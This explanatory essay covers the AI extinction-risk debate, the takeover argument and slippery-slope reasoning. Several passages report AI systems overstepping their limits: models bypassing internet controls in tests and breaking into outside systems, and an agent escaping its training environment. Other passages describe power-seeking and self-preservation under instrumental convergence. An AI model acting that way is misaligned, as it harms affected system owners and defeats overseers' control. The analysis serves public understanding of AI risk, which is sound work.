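# AI Extinction Risk: The Slippery-Slope Objection and the Charge of Unhealthy Fear

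## The argument for AI extinction risk and the two charges against it

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human being. It is one kind of existential risk, the term philosophers use for the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before today's chatbots existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated it in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

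Critics repeatedly raise two objections to the argument for AI extinction risk. One is that the argument is a slippery slope, a chain of speculation that leads from a clever program to human extinction. The other is that the people who worry about this risk are anxious, deluded or caught up in something like a cult. Critics often make both objections together, though the second is about the people who believe the argument rather than the argument itself.

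### The warning of September 2026

Both objections reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

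Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues think could happen, which is narrower than many of the headlines. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private.

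Evan Hubinger, one of those colleagues, agreed with him the same night. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make an AI's goals match what people want), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

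*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several similar, earlier warnings from more senior people. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products"; his post drew 6.1 million views. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in reception to timing, since by September the American public had already turned against the industry's data centres.

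In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like this one had helped push him to speak, though he thought the problem was broader. Some of the security specialists Hall interviewed took a calmer view of the same events and thought better security practice might be the place to start.

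Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that officials in Washington disagreed about the warning. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, while the Pentagon rejected the warning.

### The takeover argument in five links

A resignation post is not an argument, and Coxon did not spell one out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a rebuttal that he published on 10 September, presumed that Coxon was relying on something like the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That case has many versions, but the core of it is a story of takeover in five links:

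1. Someone builds superhuman AI. The human brain is a small organ that runs on about 20 watts, so there is little reason to think it marks the upper limit of intelligence, and wealthy companies are trying to go past it.
2. The AI pursues goals. Customers want systems that can finish long tasks unaided, and a system that does so has to steer towards a result and find ways round obstacles.
3. The goals conflict with ours. Developers train an AI instead of writing out its aims line by line, and they have no reliable way to ensure that it ends up with the aims they had in mind.
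4. The AI gains power that we cannot take back. Power is useful for almost any goal, and a system cleverer than its overseers might acquire it before they noticed or could act.
5. Humanity dies out. An AI with that much power could kill people because they stood in its way, or because it used up what they need to live.

The AI in the first link is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The breadth matters because a program that is superhuman only at chess has no route to the fourth link, whereas the systems Coxon expected soon would "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources."

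Many people who make the argument expect AI to do much of the work of building a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. An AI improves its own capabilities, the improved version is better at making further improvements, and the cycle repeats. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) names this as the concern that led Coxon to resign. The full loop is still hypothetical, although AI already speeds up AI research. The five links do not strictly require it, since people could in principle build a superintelligence through ordinary research. But the loop would speed up progress, and if capabilities jump in weeks, people have less time to notice trouble and less chance of understanding the system.

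The third link is misalignment, which means that an AI pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. An AI can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Incidents in Anthropic's own tests show, on a small scale, how hard it can be to tell whether misalignment has occurred. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it described these as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it said that the faulty setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in. The takeover argument requires a much larger mismatch between intended and actual goals, one that persists in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

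The argument relies on instrumental convergence to explain why a mismatch would lead to a grab for power. This is the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A system built to prove theorems and one built to raise a shop's profits will both do better with more computing power and more money, and neither can pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "whatever the goal is, it's useful to have resources." He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to disempower any other intelligent beings in its way, and he says hatred has nothing to do with it. The thesis is important to the argument because it allows someone to predict a conflict over power without knowing which goal the AI will have.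 Yudkowsky's forecast is a prediction of this kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post that shares the book's title, as saying that the AI kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with," much as humans displaced the earlier hominids.

People who accept the first four links may still doubt the fifth. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board the day after Coxon resigned. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it," and then "most people could die." He expects the loss of control but says only that the deaths could follow, and the death of most people, though horrifying, is not extinction.

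### P(doom)

Researchers often state their p(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's is "more than 10%." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable."

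These estimates are hard to compare. Amodei's 25% was his chance of things going "really, really badly," which could include disasters that people survive. Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit, while Hinton's, as Axios reports it, has none. Reporters also disagree about what Hinton was estimating. Axios applies his 10% to 20% to human extinction, while Lichtenberg applies it to "AI-driven catastrophe." Some people also count deaths from a terrorist's AI-designed virus as doom, although that scenario involves no AI takeover.

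Surveys have the same difficulty. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." This wording doesn't separate respondents who fear that everybody will die from those who fear that people will live on but lose control of their future. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, criticizes a survey graph for merging these outcomes. He writes that being disempowered is "quite a bit different than being dead," and puts his own probability of disempowerment above zero.

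Researchers in AI laboratories may use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but people outside hear something like the failure rate of an aircraft, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A single number also doesn't show where a person's doubts lie. Two researchers who both answer 10% may disagree about each of the five links.

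### Two charges

Within days of Coxon's resignation, critics had gone after both the argument and the people making it.

The first charge is that the argument is a chain of speculation that gets from a believable beginning to an unbelievable end by piling one guess on another. Critics object to different links in the chain, so anyone answering the charge has to ask which link the critic means. Hamiel objects to the start, writing that Coxon's confidence depends on "completely speculative technology that doesn't exist." Marcus concentrates on the end, and says that even someone who granted a superintelligence with a motive for conquest would still have to explain how it annihilates the whole species.

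The second charge is that the concern is a symptom of unhealthy fear. Critics have made this charge against individuals, the public at large, and a movement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded," according to the heading of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, wrote of "AI hysteria" among the public. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) tells the history of the online community around Yudkowsky under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles," and argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni are asking for public trust.

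A third accusation, of bad faith, was at least as prominent that week. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk called the affair a "psy op." Other critics said that the companies were talking up the danger to excite investors and to invite rules that only large firms could afford to follow. This accusation is easy to confuse with the second, but someone who fakes a fear for profit can hardly also be suffering from it. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Coxon gave up his equity to leave the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

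The two main charges are independent of each other. An AI researcher could be sleepless, obsessive and surrounded by people who share the obsession, and the five links could still hold, just as a hypochondriac can have a tumour. A cheerful, well-balanced researcher could also make a plain mistake at the third link.

In the autumn of 2026, some writers made one charge without the other. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario and harshly criticizes what "Doomers" have achieved, but he opens by defending Coxon against false stories about his career and his politics. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, uses the word "cult" but treats the danger as real. He complains that the company makes "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" while its stock-market flotation and the speed of the technology bring one closer. Hamiel makes both charges in one post,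 calling the laboratories an "AI psychosis factory."

How widely a belief spreads also doesn't show whether it is true. Lichtenberg explains the reaction to Coxon partly through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a mistaken one. So 100 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Hinton was in 2023, and a public panic does not make him less credible.

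It can be hard to tell which charge a critic is making. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of personal attacks on people who worry about AI. Pinker denied this and said he had mainly contributed reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" but set out to answer him.

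## What a slippery-slope argument is, and when it is a fallacy

Critics who call the case for AI extinction risk a slippery slope usually mean it is a fallacy, an argument that can sound convincing but should not convince anyone. Many logic textbooks list slippery slopes among the fallacies. But the philosophers and lawyers who have studied these arguments most closely tend to think some are good and some are bad, so critics still have to show what is wrong with this one.

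A slippery-slope argument is an argument against a first step on the ground that it will lead, by stages that are hard to stop, to a very bad outcome. The logician Alfred Sidgwick described a similar argument in 1910, which he called the thin edge of the wedge. Calling slippery-slope arguments a fallacy became common much later. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, searched Google's database of books for "slippery slope fallacy" and found no uses from 1960, then a tenfold rise that peaked in the 1990s. In 1985 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer traced the bad reputation of slippery-slope arguments to the fact that many are exaggerated, so "it is possible for the cognoscenti to sneer at all slippery slope arguments" (quoted in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*).

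### Walton's scheme and his four types

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of everyday argument, imagined a case where most people would accept a slippery-slope argument. A friend offers a student, Alice, heroin at a party, and her father wants to talk her out of taking it.

The first step is a single dose of heroin. For a while afterwards, Alice could stop whenever she liked. But heroin use has what Walton calls drivers, which push a person from one step to the next. The driver is pleasure at first and the misery of withdrawal later. Somewhere between the first dose and full addiction is a grey zone in which she loses the power to stop. People become addicted at different speeds, so she cannot know beforehand where in the zone that will happen. At the bottom of the slope, she loses her health, her career and perhaps her life. Her father concludes that she should not take the first dose.

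The grey zone stops Alice from replying that she will simply quit in time. Walton also uses it to separate slippery slopes from the larger class of arguments from negative consequences. Someone who opposes legal cannabis because it would cause more lung disease is pointing to a bad consequence without a slope. The argument becomes a slippery slope if they fear that legal cannabis would soften attitudes to harder drugs until heroin became legal too. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton's scheme still fails to separate the two kinds of argument. The dispute matters for classification, but both kinds need evidence that the bad consequence will follow.

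In his earlier book on the subject, Walton (1992) sorted slippery slopes into four types, according to what carries the argument forward:

- In a causal slope, each event brings about the next, as repeated doses of heroin produce tolerance and tolerance leads to larger doses.
- In a precedent slope, each decision becomes a reason to decide the next case the same way. When the US Supreme Court ruled on flag burning in 1989, Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could ban it could also ban the burning of state flags or copies of the Constitution. He feared that judges would end up imposing their own political preferences.
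- In a vague-boundary slope, no sharp line divides the acceptable from the unacceptable. The model is the ancient puzzle of the heap: taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that a single grain must be a heap too.
- A combined slope mixes these, usually in a climate of shifting public opinion.

The vague-boundary type is logically the weakest of the four. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a review article with the same title as Walton's book, uses speed limits as an example. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, so the exact number is arbitrary, but nobody concludes that 30 is no different from 100. Jefferson distinguishes logical slopes, in which accepting one thing is supposed to commit a person to accepting another, from empirical slopes, which are predictions about what people will do. A poor logical slope can still support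 a good empirical one, because people may fail to draw a line they could have drawn.

People who have taken several steps down a slope may judge the next step against the last one and forget where they began. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this with Han van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer. Experts accepted the forgeries even as they got worse, because they compared each new one with a group that already included his earlier fakes. They saw how awful the latest ones were only when they set all the forgeries aside and looked at the real Vermeers.

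### The missing warrant

In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. The procedure is a way to avoid faults in the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Opponents called it "the first step on the road to designer babies." *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others.

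Walton thinks the reply succeeds against the argument as it stood. The opponents named a first step and a bad outcome but gave no warrant, which is the reason for thinking that one step leads to the next. Alice's father makes an argument of the same form, and it is a good one because he supplies the warrant with facts about tolerance and withdrawal. So the fault in the designer-babies argument cannot lie in its form. The opponents might have repaired it by showing, for instance, that the new rules contained a vague clause that clinics were already trying to stretch.

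In *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, a review of the 1992 book, Van der Burg (1993) reports Walton's view that people sometimes use these arguments incorrectly but seldom commit a fallacy in doing so. Often the person giving the warning just hasn't finished the argument. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, grants that people can sometimes construct cogent slippery-slope arguments, but he would keep them out of moral and political debate because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. That is a reason to be suspicious of such arguments, but it does not help anyone faced with a cogent one.

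### Volokh's mechanisms

The law professor Eugene Volokh has in effect catalogued the possible warrants. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) counts as a slippery slope any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. This definition is broader than Walton's because it doesn't require a grey zone. Volokh's running example is the fear that a law requiring people to register their guns will lead to a law confiscating them.

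Gun registration could make confiscation cheaper. The police would know which homes to search instead of having to search every one, and some voters who had thought confiscation too expensive might change their minds. Registration could also make the searches easier to justify legally. The US Constitution restricts house searches, but an entry in the register might give the police the grounds they need.

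Sometimes the halfway position is unstable. Suppose that Britain introduces voluntary identity cards. Some voters who would prefer no cards at all would still rather have compulsory cards than a costly scheme that half works, so they now support compulsion even though their preferences haven't changed. A compromise may also be too hard to run. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, part of a version of the article that Volokh serialized on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how the US Supreme Court came within one vote of dropping the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. Or a court may rule that equal treatment requires the government to go further. For example, a state that pays for pupils to attend some private schools might have to pay for others.

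Other mechanisms change people's attitudes. People who get used to registration may start to see gun ownership as a privilege the state grants and can withdraw. Volokh suggests, in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that people often take the existence of a rule as a sign that the reasons behind it are sound. Some campaigners count on such effects. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns, wrote that the real justification for banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons," according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. People may also ignore a series of restrictions because each one is too small to be worth fighting.

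Finally, a first step can change who has political power. If registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and in time fewer voters will have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. A victory on registration could also give gun-control campaigners momentum and make legislators more willing to side with them again.

Volokh finds only two of these mechanisms fairly plausible in the case of guns: the lower cost of confiscation and the easier searches. A person could therefore reject most of the popular reasons for fearing this slope and still have some reason to fear it. He also thinks people should ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B, rather than whether one can be drawn.

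Officials who deny that a slope exists can be wrong about where they will stop. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a measure on minors' access to cigarette machines by saying there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes her alongside a report that the same commission had enacted such a ban. The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the first measure helped bring about the second.

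### How people judge the strength of a slope

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary readers can tell stronger slippery-slope arguments from weaker ones. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave sixty psychology students at Cardiff University four short arguments each, on topics ranging from voluntary euthanasia to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. The feared outcome was either likely or unlikely, and either very bad or moderately bad. The students rated each argument from 0 to 10 and found it more convincing when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse.

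In his doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) repeated the design three times with some new topics, bringing the total to 313 participants. Both effects appeared every time. In the first repeat, for example, arguments scored 5.8 on average when the outcome was likely and 4.4 when it was unlikely.

The researchers explain these results with decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. On their account, the strength of a slippery-slope argument depends on how likely the bad outcome is, given the first step, and how bad it would be. Suppose a new policy would bring a benefit of 10 units but raise the chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm from 1% to 3%. The extra two percentage points add 20 units of expected harm, so the slope is a good reason to reject the policy. If the disaster would do only 100 units of harm,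 the added expected harm is 2 units and the policy is worth having.

In the first of these cases, the disaster will probably never happen, even if the policy goes ahead. A slippery-slope argument can therefore be a good reason to refuse a step without being a good reason to expect the disaster. The severity of an outcome affects what people should do about it, but it isn't evidence that the outcome will occur.

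The experiments give weaker support to the idea that people multiply the two quantities. If they did, likelihood should make the most difference when the outcome is very bad. Three of Corner's four experiments found no significant effect of this kind. In the fourth, likelihood made more difference when the outcome was only moderately bad, the reverse of what multiplication predicts.

Another experiment in the 2006 paper examined how a slide might happen. Students read about a fictional Finnish scheme that protected areas of land with unusually many large animal species, and decided whether an area with 179 species qualified. Eleven out of 15 said yes after learning that an area with 194 species was already protected, but none of the 15 did when the protected area had 218. Other students rated a slippery-slope argument that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the one with 179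 species. Their average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. It seems that admitting one borderline case to a category makes the next case look more like a member, and that people take this into account when they judge a slippery-slope argument.

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments on how people judge these arguments. The first confirmed that probability affects how convincing people find them. The second showed that the arguments are stronger when people put similar items into the same category. In the third, participants who were more confident in their classifications rated the arguments as stronger, though this relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were. According to Jefferson, one task used arguments about assigning crimes to categories of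 punishment, and participants found a slope more convincing when its beginning and end were more alike.

These results count against the view that slippery-slope arguments persuade people only by frightening them, but they do not show how often real slides occur. Numbers of animal species are also much easier to compare than moral cases, as Jefferson points out, and people disagree about which moral cases are similar. Opponents of gay marriage who predicted that people would soon marry animals may have sincerely thought the two were similar. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) describes later research in which the speaker's characteristics influenced how people evaluated a slippery-slope argument.

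### A contested case: euthanasia law

Opponents of voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor ends the life of a patient who asks to die, have used slippery-slope arguments since at least the 1930s. They fear that legalizing it will lead doctors to end the lives of patients who have not asked. Walton's scheme divides this prediction into parts that people can check separately.

| Part of the scheme | What opponents predict | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
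|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A new law makes voluntary euthanasia an accepted practice | Practice changes once the law passes | Doctors were already doing the same thing at the same rate |
| Drivers | Vague criteria, habit and cost savings widen the practice | Doctors justify new kinds of case by their likeness to old ones | Practice stays put, or widens just as fast where euthanasia is illegal |
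| Grey zone | The authorities lose the ability to enforce limits | Many doctors break the rules and nobody stops them | Doctors report their cases, and officials act on breaches |
| Very bad end | Doctors end more lives without a request | The rate of such deaths rises because of the law | The rate stays level or falls |

Most of the argument about euthanasia has concerned the Netherlands, where doctors practised it under legal controls for years before a 2002 act gave it a statutory basis. The psychiatrist Herbert Hendin argued in 1997 that Dutch doctors had gone from accepting euthanasia for the terminally ill to accepting it for people in psychological distress. Henk Jochemsen and John Keown concluded in 1999 that the practice was poorly controlled and that doctors were still carrying out a significant share of cases illegally.

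But the evidence suggests that the very bad end has not become more likely. Rietjens and colleagues reviewed two decades of Dutch research in 2009 and found that doctors had not become more likely to end a life without an explicit request. Later figures, up to 2010, showed that such deaths fell in both the Netherlands and Belgium after they passed their euthanasia laws. Critics point to the Groningen Protocol, under which Dutch doctors may end the lives of some severely ill newborns, who cannot request it. Its defenders answer that a prosecutor examines every decision.

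The evidence up to 2010 gave some support for the early part of the slope and little for its end, though more recent figures could change that. To make the case against legalization, an opponent would also have to show that the law caused any rise and that things were worse than in countries without such a law. Supporters cannot treat the Dutch record as a guarantee either, because, as Schauer pointed out, a slide that does not happen in one society may still happen in another that differs in relevant ways.

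Figures of this kind cannot settle the logical version of the argument. Keown reasons that a doctor who grants a request for euthanasia must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing a patient who cannot ask. Someone who thinks the request itself makes euthanasia permissible can reject that reasoning without statistics.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas raises a different difficulty. If people in the future accept something we now find abhorrent, that may be a sign that we are mistaken, as people once were about interracial marriage. His point applies to slopes that end in a change of moral opinion, but not to the heroin argument, which ends in ruined health whatever anyone thinks of it.

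### The argument from fallacy

The bad end that a slippery-slope argument predicts may still happen even if the argument has a real gap. Concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued badly for it is a mistake that logicians call the argument from fallacy. Corner's thesis includes a textbook example of bad reasoning: if it is raining, the pavement will be wet; the pavement is wet; therefore it is raining. The reasoning is invalid, since someone may have hosed the pavement down, but it may still be raining.

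Someone who notices the error has lost one reason for believing in the rain, and should go back to the other evidence or check the weather. Likewise, a critic who points out a missing warrant has shown that the argument doesn't support its prediction. To show that the prediction is wrong, the critic also needs evidence, such as a safeguard that has held under pressure. An argument can also be bad even if its prediction comes true. A smoker in Princeton who shouted "slippery slope" in 1993 without giving a reason would have been right about the ban but would still have argued badly.

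### Four questions for any alleged slope

1. What is the first step, what is the bad end, and who could decline to take the step? If nobody has that choice, the argument is a forecast, and people should judge it as they would any other forecast.
2. What drives each step to the next? Every step needs a warrant of its own, and a chain of uncertain steps gets weaker as it gets longer, because the probabilities multiply.
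3. Where could people stop, and why might they fail to? Walton recommends looking for a bright line that would cut through the grey zone. Volokh would add that a line is useful only if the people in charge are likely to respect it.
4. How much does the first step raise the probability of the bad end, and how bad would that end be compared with what people would give up by refusing the step?

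## Whether the AI argument is a slippery slope, and where the slide could be stopped

The slippery-slope charge against AI risk is shorthand for the complaint that the argument for extinction depends on too many uncertain steps. Critics have usually made this complaint in other terms, and its best-known statements do not contain the words "slippery slope."

### The string of ifs

In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield listed what would have to happen for AI to become a threat. People would have to build an AI equal to a human being. That AI would have to come to fully understand how it works, and then improve itself until it became a superintelligence. The superintelligence would have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. If all that happened, Winfield wrote, "we may well have a problem," but he thought the risk improbable.

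Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted this list three years later in the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He objected that all such doomsday scenarios "involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies," and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse.

Shermer's description fits the takeover argument, but it also fits a plan to open a bridge next spring, which depends on the steel arriving, the welds holding and the inspectors approving the work. To show that a prediction will probably fail, a critic has to give reasons for doubting particular conditions, since listing them only shows where the prediction could fail.

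Winfield's list also makes the chain look more accidental than it is, because it treats the superintelligence starting to consume resources as one more piece of bad luck. Defenders of the takeover argument expect this step because of instrumental convergence. They may be mistaken, but Winfield's list leaves out their reason and so doesn't answer it. The takeover argument also doesn't require an AI that fully understands itself. Engineers already improve AI systems they understand poorly, and an AI might do the same.

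Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, gives a different reason for doubt. He thinks people who worry about superintelligence have singled out one possibility and given it more attention than it deserves. Suppose someone asks you to imagine that we invent faster-than-light travel within a century, then describes the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. By the end, you will want to stop the research immediately and forget about climate change.

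A vivid story can make a remote possibility feel close. But while physics gives us strong grounds for thinking that nothing can travel faster than light, no comparable law forbids a machine cleverer than a person, and several rich companies are trying to build one. Shermer's other main reason is also weaker now. He wrote that AI had developed much more slowly than people predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the capabilities of the leading models as "rapidly accelerating" and explained why the company had delayed some of its own training to work on safeguards.

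### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, warned against the first-step fallacy, which is to take a limited early success as a sign that the same path leads all the way to the goal. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives the example of a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way.

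Dreyfus thought AI researchers would have to stop because their methods could take them no further. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about slippery slopes, which is that people will find it hard to stop. He was answering optimists who kept promising humanlike machines, and his objection applies to the pessimists only because they expect the same machines.

If the objection is right, the takeover argument fails at its first step. Bishop, a computer scientist, supports it partly with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, though he understood no Chinese. Bishop concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. He adds that a machine without understanding or consciousness has no goals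 of its own, so it would have no reason to try to subjugate anyone unless an engineer had programmed it to.

A system that could plan, persuade and break into computers would be dangerous even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense. AI systems already do things their engineers have tried to prevent. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it off. Its designers had not programmed it to get out, whether or not we say it had a goal.

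The monkey analogy doesn't settle how far present methods will go, because an early rocket also got only a little nearer the moon, and later rockets reached it. Bishop's example of recent progress was a network that had learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but that doesn't prove the progress will continue.

Bishop still fears that automated systems will interact in ways nobody intended. He gives the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that kept raising their prices in response to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. He also worries that armed robots facing each other across the Korean border might escalate a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation in a similar way. So a person can reject the idea of superintelligence and still believe in a causal slope that ends in mass death.

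### The takeover argument as a slope

Whether the takeover argument counts as a slippery slope depends partly on what it is used for. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to urge the world not to build a superintelligence, which makes it an argument against taking a step. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a forecast. For a single company, the argument falls somewhere in between, because the company can refuse to build a superintelligence, but its refusal may not prevent the outcome if its rivals carry on.

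The takeover argument gives a cause for each step, from commercial competition at the first to instrumental convergence at the fourth, so critics have to examine these causes one at a time. *The Economist* could answer the opponents of three-parent babies in a sentence because they had offered no such causes.

If the AI argument is a slippery slope at all, it is a causal one. Nobody argues that accepting a chatbot logically commits people to accepting extinction, or that the first model sets a precedent for the last.

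The AI argument is unusual even as a causal slippery slope. Alice gradually loses her ability to give up heroin, and she might notice this happening. In the takeover argument, people could lose control of AI quickly, at a level of capability that nobody can identify beforehand. Many small steps lead up to that point, such as a slightly better model, a slightly longer task or one more permission, but losing control would not be another small step.

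Avoiding AI research would also mean giving up its benefits. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) gives the example of cancer treatment, where machine learning could find patterns in billions of data points that no doctor could follow. He accepts that AI research raises the risk of extinction by a hostile superintelligence from zero to something low. He compares this to going for a morning jog, which briefly raises your chance of a heart attack but is still sensible for most healthy people. The comparison works only if the risk really is low, and even then the developers of a superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives, not just their own as a jogger does.

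### Slopes without a takeover

Two other arguments for existential risk fit Walton's scheme much better, and neither of them requires an AI to seize power.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a loss of human control through many small handovers to AI. They start by observing that large institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that mistreats all of them is likely to run into trouble. Even a culture depends on people to make and pass on its songs, stories and ideas.

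Now suppose AI can do more and more of this work, and more cheaply. A manager replaces some of her staff because her competitors have already done so. An official lets an AI system draft decisions, then lets it make the routine ones. Each choice is reasonable by itself. But as wages fall as a share of the economy, governments start to get their revenue from automated companies instead of from people's work. Some states that rely on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and the same could become true of many more states.

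Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. Companies that have grown rich through automation can pay for political influence, which can win them laws that allow more automation. AI-made media could persuade people that these changes are normal or desirable. In the end, people might still vote and shop but have little effect on what happens, and no way to get their influence back. Kulveit and his colleagues count such a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI plots against anyone.

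The AI argument has each part of a slippery slope. The first step is delegating a task to AI, and cost, competition and habit drive further delegation. The grey zone is very wide, because there is no single handover at which people lose control, and people can easily judge each new handover against the last one, as the art experts judged each new Van Meegeren against his earlier fakes. Volokh's point about first steps that change who has political power also applies, since each round of automation could weaken the people with most reason to oppose the next.

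There are good reasons to doubt that the slide would end in extinction. Pensioners do no paid work but still have a great deal of political power in many democracies, so economic usefulness is not the only source of influence. Governments can tax automated companies and share out the money. Human shareholders would still own the companies, at least at first, though that might do little for people without shares. Kulveit's argument depends on these protections weakening together, and it's hard to say how likely that is. It also needs a further step to reach extinction, since people can lose control of their future and still be alive. They could die out later if the economy stopped providing what they needed, but why it would stop needs a separate explanation.

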